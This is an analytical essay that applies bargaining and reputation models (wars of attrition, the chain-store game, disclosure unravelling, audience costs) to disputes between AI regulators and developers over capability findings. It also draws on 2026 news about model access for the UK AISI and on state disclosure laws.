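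Another assumption is that the parties reason their way to an equilibrium. Wolitzky asked in 2012 what a player could guarantee itself if it knew only that its opponent was responding sensibly to some belief. A player with probability $z$ of being bound by its own announcement can secure $1/(1-\ln z)$ of the stake from a flexible opponent. This share is 0.30 when $z$ is one in ten and 0.13 when $z$ is one in a thousand. To secure 0.30, the regulator would announce a demand that starts at 0.30 and rises by 2% a day to compensate it for delay, reaching the whole stake after about 60 days. The guaranteed share is roughly half of what the regulator expects in the base equilibrium, so the rest of its payoff there depends on both sides' beliefs being correct.

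Deadlines change the prediction too. Suppose a deal becomes worthless after some uncertain date, perhaps because a newer model will make the old one irrelevant. Fanning showed in 2016 that agreements then cluster at the start and just before the deadline. If obstinate types with fixed demands are very rare and varied enough, patience no longer matters. In the example, the regulator would get 0.5 instead of 0.75, because the dispute lasts until the final days, when delay would hurt both sides equally.

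In a model by Fanning, an event on a known date, such as an election, will make holding out more damaging for one side, but nobody knows which. Both sides make extreme demands and wait for the event, even when either is very unlikely to be the kind that never gives way. Some compromises would benefit both, but proposing one only improves what the opponent can fall back on after waiting.

### Secret costs as well as obstinacy

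So far we have assumed that everyone knows how much delay hurts each side. But a developer may well hide its losses from delay, and the effect depends on exactly what it hides.

Suppose the developer's daily cost of delay is either 6% or 2% and only the developer knows which. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied this case in 2015. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, the 2015 study found that when obstinate types have fixed demands and are very rare, the outcome is the same as if everyone knew that the developer was patient (2%). In the example, any chance that the developer is patient, however small, lowers the regulator's share from 0.75 to 0.5. There is still almost no delay. But if obstinate types can also delay their first demand, patient developers wait to show that they are patient, and the regulator does better.

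A minimum causes more trouble when it is secret. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a buyer who doesn't know a seller's production cost. In a dispute over a finding, the regulator can be treated as the buyer and the developer as the seller. The production cost then corresponds to the smallest share of the stake the developer would accept. Below that share, it would rather leave the product off the market.

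Suppose both sides' daily cost of delay is 2% and the developer's minimum is either 0.1 or 0.7. The regulator can offer the developer 0.85, which splits the surplus above the higher minimum equally. Every developer accepts this, and the regulator keeps 0.15. It can also offer 0.55, which splits the surplus above the lower minimum equally. A developer with the lower minimum accepts, and the regulator keeps 0.45. A developer with the higher minimum refuses because it would lose by accepting. Everyone then knows that it won't give way, so it doesn't need to moderate its demand to build a reputation. It demands the entire stake, and the regulator eventually concedes everything.

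The lower offer is better for the regulator if the chance of the lower minimum exceeds one in three, but it also makes delay unavoidable. A developer with a minimum of 0.1 gains 0.45 by accepting but would gain 0.9 by posing as the other type, if the pose succeeded immediately. The delay must therefore cut that 0.9 at least in half, which takes about 35 days at a discount rate of 2% a day. This delay doesn't shrink as obstinacy becomes rarer.

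Pei and Vairo proved that such delays occur exactly when the gap between the two minimums is large enough and the lower one is likely enough. They cite work by Fanning, from the same year, in which bargaining is efficient. That work assumes many possible values close together, and in it no flexible player is ever indifferent about accepting an obstinate type's demand. Pei and Vairo have the uninformed side make the first offer because, if the informed side went first, its offer would be a signal and several equilibria would return.

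In an extension of the model, the seller chooses its production cost by deciding whether to invest in a better technology before bargaining. In a capability dispute, the investment might be a system for staged access that lowers the developer's cost of complying with restrictions. The developer may decline to build it, even if it would pay for itself, because it expects the regulator to demand more afterwards. This can happen even though the regulator can't see whether the developer has invested. The problem arises only when the benefit of the investment is large, because otherwise the regulator wouldn't gain from demanding more.

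### Experiments and field evidence

Early bargaining experiments showed people holding to particular demands. In a 1979 study that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of subjects divide the chance of winning a prize by exchanging messages before a deadline. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always divided the chance equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around either an equal chance for each or a 75% chance for the subject with the smaller prize, which equalised their expected winnings. Many pairs agreed only near the deadline, and some never did. People seem most likely to be obstinate about demands they think are fair, and when there are two notions of fairness, each side can sincerely believe in the one that suits it.

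In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model directly. Two bargainers named their demands simultaneously. If the demands were incompatible, both stayed fixed while a clock ran until one bargainer gave way. In some treatments, subjects didn't know whether they were facing another person or a computer programmed never to retreat from a certain demand. In a control treatment, they always faced a person.

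Subjects imitated the computer's demand more often when they might be mistaken for the computer, as the theory predicts. Some instead opened by asking only for what the computer's demand would leave them. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had predicted such accommodating types in a 2003 evolutionary model, in which an obstinate type survives only alongside another that demands exactly the remainder.

The theory predicted amounts and timing less well. Many subjects asked for an equal split even when they could have imitated the computer. Embrey and colleagues found that aggressive demands were more common, and conflicts longer, than the model predicts. If bargainers over capability findings behaved the same way, the 0.19 lost to delay in the base example would be an underestimate. Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful where the source of obstinacy is well established, which favours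 applying it to a published legal mandate over a vague suspicion that the other side is stubborn.

How much people imitate obstinate bargainers also depends on gender. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues likewise introduced bargainers who never backed down. Men imitated them more than women did when participants didn't know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when they did. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs. Abreu and Gul's model would produce these differences only if patience or beliefs about obstinacy varied with gender.

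Experiments also support the reasoning that leads from Myerson to Abreu and Gul, at least when only one division seems fair. Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman had one subject make all the offers until the pair agreed. Most pairs settled on a nearly equal split almost immediately. Divisions were less equal in the one-shot version, where a refusal ends the game. The chance that the responder would insist on half seems to have been enough to make the proposer offer it.

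Evidence from real disputes is more about private information than obstinacy. Wolitzky summarises studies of union contract negotiations, in which strikes seem to be more frequent and longer when there is more uncertainty about what the other side knows. This agrees with the general theory, but one side rarely surrenders completely, and compromises are more common than they would be in a war of attrition. Studies of eBay offers and similar data also find substantial delay, as well as more permanent disagreement and more offers that split the difference than the models predict.

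The model is least realistic about compromise. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, a dispute that is not settled by the opening demands ends with one side accepting the other's original terms. Actual negotiators change their offers a little at a time without giving in completely. The model's account of delay may still be right, but its predictions about final terms are much less reliable. If a regulator demands a restriction of 0.8 and a developer demands 0.6 for itself, which implies a restriction of 0.4, they would probably settle somewhere in between, but the model allows only those two values.

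## Repeated disputes between a regulator and developers

The bargaining models discussed so far cover a single dispute. But the large developers release new AI models every few months, so a regulator that settles with one developer will soon face another dispute with it or a rival, and the first outcome will affect the next. Developers may challenge a regulator more often after it gives way, and the regulator may ask for more from a developer that has accepted a restriction or shown that it can operate under one.

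### One developer after another

Suppose a regulator will issue findings against a series of developers, one at a time, and always demands a restriction of 0.3. Each developer either complies or challenges the finding. After a challenge, the regulator can withdraw the finding or take it to a contest. A contest would impose a restriction of 0.1 on average and, separately, lower the regulator's payoff by 0.25 and the developer's by 0.5. The regulator would end up 0.15 worse off than if it withdrew, so in a single dispute a flexible regulator withdraws. A developer that foresees this will challenge the finding.

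Repetition alone doesn't help the regulator. In the last dispute it has no later developer to deter, so it withdraws. In the dispute before that, everyone knows how the last one will go, so fighting achieves nothing, and the same reasoning extends back to the first dispute. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox in 1978. His example was a chain with a possible rival in each of many markets. The reasoning implies that the chain never fights, even though it seems obvious that it should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

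Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by adding a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. The regulator's equivalent is a small reputation $z$ for obstinacy, which is the probability that it takes every challenge to a contest. Kreps and Wilson write the payoffs as follows.

| What happens | Developer | Flexible regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | $0$ | $a$ |
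| Developer challenges, regulator withdraws | $b$ | $0$ |
| Developer challenges, contest follows | $b-1$ | $-1$ |

The parameter $b$ is the developer's gain from an unopposed challenge, divided by the difference between its payoffs from an unopposed challenge and a contest. In the example, an unopposed challenge saves the developer 0.3, and a contest would leave it 0.6 worse off than an unopposed challenge, so $b = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. The parameter $a$ is the regulator's gain from compliance divided by its loss from a contest. These are 0.3 and 0.15, so $a = 2$.

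A developer that expects the regulator to fight with probability $f$ gets $b - f$ on average from challenging, so it complies if $f > b$. In the last dispute only an obstinate regulator fights, so $f = z$ and the developer complies if $z > b$.

With two disputes left, a flexible regulator whose reputation already exceeds $b$ will fight, because the contest costs it 1 and the last developer's compliance then brings it more than 1. A regulator with a lower reputation can't fight every time. Everyone would expect the fight, its reputation would stay where it was, and the last developer would challenge anyway. It can't always withdraw either, since a fight would then prove that it was obstinate and be well worth the cost. It therefore fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to exactly $b$. By Bayes' rule $z/f = b$, so $f = z/b$, and the developer complies if $z/b > b$, or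 $z > b^2$. (The last developer, now indifferent, complies with probability $1/a$, which makes the regulator willing to mix.) Each earlier dispute adds another factor of $b$, so with $n$ disputes left a developer complies if

$$z > b^n$$

With $b = 0.5$ and a regulator's reputation of 0.1, no developer challenges while four or more disputes remain, because the threshold is then at most $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. When three remain, the threshold rises to 0.125 and the next developer challenges. A flexible regulator then fights with probability 1/3, and fighting raises its reputation to 0.25. In a series of twenty disputes, the first 17 developers comply and the regulator gets nothing, on average, from the last three. If everyone knew that it was flexible, it would get nothing from any of them. Even with a reputation of 0.001, it faces no challenge until nine disputes remain.

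The size of the demand matters too. The next table keeps the regulator's reputation at 0.1 and compares different values for the restriction it always demands.

| Demand | $b$ | Developers that comply before the first challenge, out of 20 | Regulator's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 17 | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 15 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 8 | 4.0 |

A regulator that demands more gains more from each developer that complies, but it also gives developers more reason to challenge it, so challenges start sooner. Excessive demands therefore still backfire when disputes are repeated, as Abreu and Gul found, but the prediction that a weak regulator always backs down no longer holds.

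### What the result depends on

The chain-store model requires that a contest hurt both sides. In the basic game at the start, a contest was worth 0.4 to the regulator, so it would have fought any challenge even in a single dispute and needed no reputation. The model suits findings that a regulator would rather drop than defend, for instance because its legal powers are doubtful. The regulator must also gain more from compliance than it loses in a contest ($a > 1$). Kreps and Wilson found that early challenges are still deterred when $a$ is smaller, but the last few disputes become more complicated. Later developers must also know how earlier disputes ended.

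Even very slight doubt about the regulator can deter challenges. Every developer might know that the regulator is flexible but be unsure whether the others know it. The regulator would then fight a challenge from one developer to keep the others unsure, and the prospect of that fight can be enough to deter each of them.

A more serious weakness is that the modeller chooses what the developers are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice of this small doubt could produce almost any result in a long game, and they said that game theory does not help in making the choice. They also conceded that reputations in their model break easily. If the regulator withdraws once, developers learn that it is flexible, and every later developer challenges it.

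*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) allows for more types of regulator and developer. When its model is applied to findings, the regulator's loss from a contest and each developer's loss from complying are private, and the regulator may be a type that never fights. Developers for which compliance is unusually costly may then challenge early findings. There can't be many challenges, because each one the regulator fights strengthens its reputation for fighting. Suppose every developer values a contest at 0, an unopposed challenge at 1, and compliance at 0.75 or more. If developers initially see about a one in a thousand chance that the regulator is obstinate, a regulator that always fights will face at most four challenges, however long the series. At one in a million, the limit is nine. A new regulator should therefore expect a few early challenges, and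 a challenge to its first finding doesn't mean that deterrence has failed.

### When the developer also has a reputation

The analysis so far assumes that developers are known to be flexible. Under that assumption, it makes no difference whether the regulator faces twenty developers once each or one developer twenty times. It does matter if a returning developer may be obstinate, meaning that it gains from challenging even when the regulator fights. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and Kreps and Wilson showed that the relationship becomes a war of attrition spread over many disputes.

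They solved it for disputes that follow one another very quickly. The two sides are evenly matched when

$$z_R = z_D^{\,a(1-b)/b}$$

where $z_R$ and $z_D$ are the regulator's and the developer's reputations. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so a regulator with a reputation of 0.1 is a match for a developer with a reputation of 0.32. The regulator can afford the lower reputation because it gains twice as much from winning, relative to what fighting costs it.

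If the developer's reputation is also 0.1, the developer gives in at the start with probability 0.68, and the regulator can expect 68% of what it would gain from permanent compliance. If the developer's reputation is 0.5, the regulator gives in at the start with probability 0.6 and can expect to gain nothing. The regulator's reputation gains it almost everything against a developer known to be flexible, but nothing if the developer's own reputation is high enough.

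A start-up that expects only one dispute has no reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson found that when opponents are alike and each plays once, even the first opponent nearly always gives in if it is flexible. A regulator's record against small firms may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would fare against a large developer.

Some relations between governments and developers look like a repeated contest between the same two parties. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe how the Trump administration told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. One court permanently blocked a key designation, and an appeals court upheld another. By June the two were in a new dispute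 over export controls. The February dispute was about contract terms, not a capability finding, but it gave each side evidence of how far the other would go.

A regulator may also face two developers at the same time. *Reputational Spillovers* analyses this case with one central player and two opponents, all of whom are equally patient and insist on fixed shares. The disputes are linked because everyone sees who gives way, and the central player is obstinate in both disputes or in neither. If the regulator is the central player and its reputation is at least as high as each developer's, the link makes no difference. If one developer has the highest reputation of the three, the regulator never gains from the link, and it loses when its reputation lies between the two developers'.

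Suppose a regulator with a reputation of 0.1 faces two developers with reputations of 0.2 and 0.05. If the disputes were separate, the regulator would give way at once to the first developer half the time, and the second developer would give way at once to the regulator half the time. If the disputes are linked, giving way to the first developer also means giving way to the second. The weaker developer gains from this, especially if the regulator's dispute with the stronger developer is the bigger one, and the stronger developer loses. A reputation for toughness helps whoever has it in bilateral bargaining, but here the regulator would do better if it could keep the two disputes separate. Handling them one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the prospect of the second dispute can force the regulator to give way at once in the first, even when all three reputations are equal.

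### Why a developer may hide a cheap fix

A reputation for obstinacy carries over from one dispute to the next, and so does what the regulator learns about how much restriction a developer would accept. Suppose a developer that can easily stage access would accept a restriction of up to 0.7 to avoid a contest, while one that can't would accept only 0.3. The regulator can't tell which type it faces, and it will face the same developer again over the next model.

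If the developer accepts a demand of 0.5 today, the regulator infers that it has the cheap fix and demands 0.7 next time, which leaves the developer no better off than a contest would. If it refuses, the regulator concludes that it has no fix and demands 0.3 next time, leaving a developer with the fix 0.4 better off. Let $\delta$ be the weight of the next dispute relative to this one. A developer with the fix accepts a demand $y$ today only if

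$$0.7 - y \ge 0.4\,\delta$$

In a single dispute, $\delta$ is zero and a developer with a cheap fix accepts any demand up to 0.7. If the next dispute matters half as much as this one, it accepts only up to 0.5. If the two disputes matter equally, the limit is 0.3, which a developer without the fix would also accept. No demand can then fully separate the two types, and some developers with a cheap fix will go to a contest only to hide that they have it.

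Economists call this the ratchet effect, because demands tighten after each success and don't loosen again. It also applies to capabilities. A developer that shows a regulator how to get the best performance out of its model also shows the regulator how to test the next model, and may then face stricter terms. The seller in Pei and Vairo's model has a similar worry within a single dispute, and declines to invest in better technology for fear of tougher bargaining.

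The problem would disappear if the regulator could commit to making the same demand next time, whatever it learned. A published rule that fixes the terms for two or three model generations comes close to such a commitment, but it would also stop the regulator from responding to real changes in danger.

A past settlement can affect the next one even if nobody learns anything from it. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players who divide a new unit of surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, that period's surplus is lost. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached. Pei proved that this use of precedent can make players less greedy, even though a large share today becomes the starting point for tomorrow.

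If past divisions had no influence, neither player would ever commit to claiming less than everything, and their payoffs would total at most 1. If each player's payoff were the square root of their share, an equal split would give them a total of 1.41. When past divisions do have influence, there are equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs both claim exactly half in almost every period. A player who stays flexible risks the other side taking everything and making that the new starting point, and claiming half protects against this.

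This result is more encouraging than the ratchet effect, but it relies on a stronger assumption, that neither player has private information. Pei also shows only that fair equilibria exist, not that players will reach them. A precedent that both sides can see may keep demands moderate, but hidden costs and capabilities still give the developer a reason to look weaker than it is.

### Sharing evidence without a contract

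A long relationship can also make honesty worthwhile. In the earlier dispute where each side holds half of the evidence and both name terms at once, each side loses 0.1 if there is a contest. Contests occur 82% of the time, so each side loses 0.082 per dispute on average. Both would avoid this loss if they reported their evidence honestly and settled on the terms a contest would impose. They can't do this in a single dispute, because a developer with a signal of 1 could claim a signal of 0 and cut the restriction by 0.5.

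Suppose that a lie comes to light before the next dispute with probability $d$, and that the two sides then stop sharing for good. Honesty pays even for the side with the most to gain from lying if

$$0.5 \le d\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times 0.082$$

$\delta$ must be at least 0.86 if lies always come to light, and at least 0.96 if only one in four does. If $\delta$ is the chance of another dispute, the two sides must expect about seven disputes in the first case and about 25 in the second, counting the present one. Repetition therefore weakens the prediction that private evidence leads to contests, but overturns it only if the two sides expect many disputes.

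The same threat can limit the ratchet effect. If a regulator tightens the terms based on what a developer candidly disclosed, it gains once and then learns nothing more from that developer.

Even a very long relationship doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each side expects the other to hide its evidence, neither has a reason to start sharing. Milgrom and Roberts found the same ambiguity in a chain-store game with no last round. In one equilibrium, a chain that everyone knows to be flexible deters all its rivals, because a single retreat would lead them all to enter, but in another it never fights and every rival enters. Infinitely many other equilibria lie between these two, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

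### When the developer can walk away

In the chain-store model, the developers can't avoid the regulator, but a tester that relies on voluntary access is in a weaker position because developers can withhold their models. Suppose that testing is worth 0.1 per model to a developer, perhaps because outside experts find flaws it missed, and that three tests in ten lead to a finding. If each finding ends in a restriction of 0.3, the developer loses 0.09 per model on average, which is less than it gains, so it keeps cooperating. At 0.4, the best demand in the earlier table, it loses 0.12 and stops cooperating. The developers most likely to produce dangerous models are the first to withdraw. At a restriction of 0.3, any developer that expects more than one test in three to end in a finding does better by withholding its models.

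In September 2026 this appeared to be happening to the UK's AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already left the institute out once. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then described reports that AISI would not get the models both companies launched on September 22. AISI had published an unflattering report on both companies' models in August, so one could read this as retaliation.

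Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the earlier model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which makes a general boycott unlikely.

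The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the others, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI received the models at issue in September. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he describes weeks of talks with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to models before release.

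The episode is therefore poor evidence that developers punish critical testers. It fits the chain-store model somewhat better, with Washington as the tough player. Anthropic appears to have followed an informal request from the government, which it had sued earlier in the year, although the company may simply have agreed that American agencies should test first. The government's reversal on British testing fits the model less well. In the model, one retreat permanently destroys a reputation for toughness. Few developers would conclude from this reversal that the government will now give way on everything, because two days before the Telegraph's story Trump's AI task force had told them that they must report security incidents.

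### How long the relationship really lasts

All these results depend on how much the next dispute matters, and people may overestimate that. In the chain-store game, a flexible regulator that fights loses 1 now and can gain at most $a$ in every later dispute. Fighting is worthwhile only if $a\delta/(1-\delta)$ is at least 1, so $\delta$ must be at least $1/(a+1)$, or one third in the example. Kreps and Wilson showed that below that level, a flexible regulator gives way at the first challenge, and developers comply only if its reputation exceeds $b$, as in a single dispute.

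Staff turnover can push an official below this level. The US centre that tests AI models hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader. An official who expects to leave before the next dispute has little reason to fight a hard dispute for a successor's benefit. A reputation based on a statute or a fixed procedure would survive such departures better than one based on a person.

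A known departure date weakens deterrence more than an uncertain one. If a regulator with a reputation of 0.1 is certain to leave after three disputes, the first developer challenges. If the regulator instead has a one-in-three chance of leaving after each dispute, it still faces three disputes on average, but $\delta$ is two thirds. Kreps and Wilson's rule still holds whenever $\delta$ exceeds $1/a$, which is one half here, so nobody challenges at the start as long as the series could go on for many more disputes.

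Changes in government policy also limit cooperation. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If there is a one-in-ten chance before each release that the US government will cut off AISI's access, $\delta$ can't exceed 0.9. That is enough to sustain honest sharing if every lie is detected, but not if only one in four is.

Replacing a model also shortens the time in which a developer's lie about it is likely to be discovered, because few people have a reason to check claims about a model that is off the market. The developer keeps its reputation for obstinacy, however, since the same people still run the company. A regulator that keeps access to retired models and goes on testing them gives developers more reason to be honest about current ones.

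## How public reporting changes settlement

In most of the models so far, what the two sides learn about each other stays between them. Real disputes over capability findings are more public, because developers publish test results, journalists report findings that neither side wanted to discuss, and some laws now force companies to disclose what they know. The developer's test results, the regulator's evidence, each side's demands, and the settlement terms can all become public. Publishing accurate evidence usually helps the parties agree, while publishing demands tends to make them more stubborn. Publishing the terms mainly affects later disputes.

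### Test results

Suppose a developer's signal $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 (clean) to 1 (alarming). The developer can publish the signal or stay silent, but can't falsify it. The regulator imposes a restriction equal to the published signal. If the developer is silent, the restriction equals the average signal of all silent developers.

If nobody published, the regulator would restrict everyone by 0.5, so developers with signals below 0.5 would do better to publish. The developers still silent would then average 0.75, which would give those below 0.75 a reason to publish as well. The average of the rest would then rise to 0.875, and so on until only a developer with a signal of 1 had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved a version of it in 1981, for sellers who know the quality of their goods. If unravelling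 worked perfectly, developers would publish without a law forcing them to.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why it often stops early. Suppose a developer has run the test with probability $q$, and one that hasn't can't prove it. Silent developers then include some that have nothing to publish, whose systems are average. Let $t$ be the signal at which a tested developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. It must equal the average signal behind silence:

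$$t = \frac{\tfrac12(1-q) + \tfrac12\,q\,(1-t^2)}{1-qt} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

If half of developers have run the test, $t$ is 0.59, and the most alarming 41% of results stay hidden. The hidden share falls to 24% if 90% of developers have run the test, and is still 9% if 99% have. Developers with the worst results gain from hiding them, at the expense of developers that never tested. At $q = 0.9$, a developer with a signal of 1 gets a restriction of 0.76, and so does a developer that never tested and whose system is only average.

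A regulator can learn a great deal from a rule that requires developers to disclose only which tests they have run. Once everyone knows a result exists, a developer's silence can no longer mean that it didn't run the test, so unravelling can resume.

Disclosure will still be incomplete if publication is costly. Suppose publishing costs the developer 0.1. A developer with a signal of 0.8 is then indifferent, because it loses 0.9 either way: 0.8 plus the 0.1 cost if it publishes, or the average of the signals from 0.8 to 1 if it stays silent. The most alarming fifth of results therefore stay hidden, even though everyone knows that the tests took place.

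Forcing developers to publish every result can also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument about product quality in 1985. If publication is compulsory and everyone believes an untested developer when it says it has no result, that developer is restricted by 0.5. Testing leads to the same average restriction, so a developer that has to pay for the test won't run it. Without the duty to publish, the regulator would suspect a silent developer of hiding a bad result, and the developer would test to clear itself. A duty to publish therefore works best alongside a duty to test.

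### The regulator's evidence

In the one-round model where the regulator makes a final demand, publishing the regulator's signal raised the settlement rate from 7.5% to 40%. That calculation assumed the published signal was exact and the developer trusted it. But a public report may be inaccurate, which can do harm in a war of attrition.

Recall the dispute in which the regulator demands 0.8 of the stake and the developer demands 0.6. Delay costs them 2% and 6% a day, and each is obstinate with probability 0.1. Now suppose that an obstinate regulator is obstinate because it holds strong evidence, and that an independent tester publishes a report before either side can give way. The report supports the finding with probability 0.9 if the regulator is obstinate and 0.3 if it is flexible. By Bayes' rule, a supportive report raises the regulator's reputation to

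$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25$$

An unsupportive one lowers it to 0.01/0.64, or about 0.016.

After a supportive report, the regulator's reputation is 0.25 and would take 46 days to reach 1, compared with 115 days for the developer's. The developer therefore concedes immediately with probability 0.748. After an unsupportive report, the regulator's reputation is 0.016 and would take 139 days to reach 1, so the regulator concedes immediately with probability 0.506. Supportive reports occur 36% of the time, so public reporting raises the overall chance of immediate settlement from 0.536 to 0.593.

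Public reporting mostly shifts payoffs from the flexible regulator to the flexible developer. The flexible regulator's expected payoff falls from 0.614 to 0.490 because it can no longer pass for a regulator with strong evidence, while the flexible developer's rises from 0.2 to 0.330. The amount lost to delay hardly changes, falling from 0.186 to 0.181. A regulator with strong evidence gains, because the developer now gives way to it at once 67% of the time instead of 54%.

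In the next table, the probability that the report supports a regulator with strong evidence varies, while the probability that it supports a flexible regulator stays at 0.3. The payoffs are for flexible sides.

| Chance of support if the evidence is strong | Settled at once | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 54% | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 27% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
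| 90% | 59% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 88% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

A slightly less accurate report, one that is 80% accurate, halves the chance of immediate settlement. If it is unsupportive, it reduces the regulator's reputation to 0.031, which makes the two sides almost exactly matched, so neither has much reason to give way at the start. Greater accuracy helps in this example, but the 80% accurate report is worse than no report. These figures depend on the prior reputations, so they don't give a general standard of accuracy for public reports.

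Being able to suppress an unsupportive report doesn't help the regulator here if the developer knows that the tester wrote a report, because the developer will read silence as bad news for the regulator. If the developer is unsure whether the tester wrote one, Dye's argument applies to the regulator too.

A side's alternatives to a deal can also be public or secret. *Transparency of Outside Options in Bargaining* (Hwang and Li, 2017) studies a seller who proposes prices to a buyer, who may receive a better alternative at a random time. If both see the alternative arrive, the buyer takes it immediately, and bargaining before then is quick. If only the buyer sees it, bargaining can take longer and have several equilibria. Before an alternative arrives, the buyer would prefer its arrival to be public, but once one has arrived in private, the buyer prefers to hide it. A developer negotiating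 over a restriction might similarly hide a large order from a country where the restriction doesn't apply. A rule requiring the developer to disclose such orders would have to be in place before one arrived.

### Demands made in public

A leader who makes a demand in public and then abandons it may lose votes, customers or the respect of staff. James Fearon called these losses audience costs in his 1994 model of international crises, which resembles a war of attrition. He found that the side whose audience would punish it more for backing down is less likely to do so.

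Suppose that, in the dispute above, a side that has made its demand public loses an extra 0.1 if it gives way. If the developer has gone public, conceding is worth 0.1 to it instead of 0.2, so it loses 6% of 0.1, or 0.006, by waiting a day. Its gain if the regulator gives way rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The regulator can therefore give way at a daily rate of 0.006/0.5, or 1.2%, instead of 3%, and the developer will still be willing to wait. If the regulator has gone public, the same calculation lowers the developer's rate from 2% to 1.2%.

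| Who has made its demand public | Gives way at the start | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Lost | Still open after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Developer, 54% | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 10% |
| Regulator | Developer, 75% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Developer | Regulator, 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Both | Neither | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 49% |

Each side gains by making its demand public if the other hasn't, but does better to keep its demand private if the other has already gone public. This gives an advantage to the side that goes first. If both rush to do so, they may end up with the worst outcome in the table, in which they lose 60% of the stake to delay and embarrassment and half of the disputes are still open after a month. This is a reason to keep demands confidential while talks continue, even if the evidence is public.

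The size of audience costs is uncertain. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that people disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then backed down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that such costs had rarely decided actual crises, partly because leaders avoid specific threats and partly because voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Companies and agencies can be vague too. For example, a developer that announces it "takes the finding seriously" can settle on almost any terms without embarrassment.

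### The terms of settlement

Both sides may want to keep a settlement confidential. Daughety and Reinganum studied this in *Hush Money* (1999) and later work. They consider a defendant who has harmed several people. The outcome of the first case can alert later plaintiffs or help them judge how strong their own cases are, so the first plaintiff can charge the defendant for keeping quiet.

A regulator can also gain from secrecy at another regulator's expense. Suppose the earlier developer, which hides a cheap way to stage access, will next face a foreign regulator in a dispute that matters half as much. If today's terms are public, the developer will accept a restriction of at most 0.5, for fear of revealing the cheap fix. If the foreign regulator can't tell that there was a dispute, the developer will accept up to 0.7. The first regulator gains up to 0.2 by offering secrecy, and the foreign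 one loses the information it needed to ask for more.

Confidential terms can increase the number of settlements while making the public less safe. In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum found that a company able to settle confidentially sells less safe products on average than one committed to openness, because secrecy reduces what it loses when a product fails. They also found that customers who understand this may buy less, so some companies would prefer to commit to openness if they could do it cheaply. Such a commitment is less valuable to an AI developer if the people its model could harm are not its customers.

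### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most explicit duties. It requires major developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The framework must explain how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of those risks. It may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why.

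The duty to summarise assessments reduces the ambiguity that Dye described, because a developer can no longer pretend that it did no assessment. The right to redact restores some of that ambiguity, because readers know that something is missing but can't tell whether the developer removed it for safety or to protect its own interests.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes broadly similar duties to publish a framework and also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act relies more on private reporting. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they send detailed evaluations and incident reports to the AI Office. The regulator learns more about the developer this way, but outsiders get little information for judging either of them.

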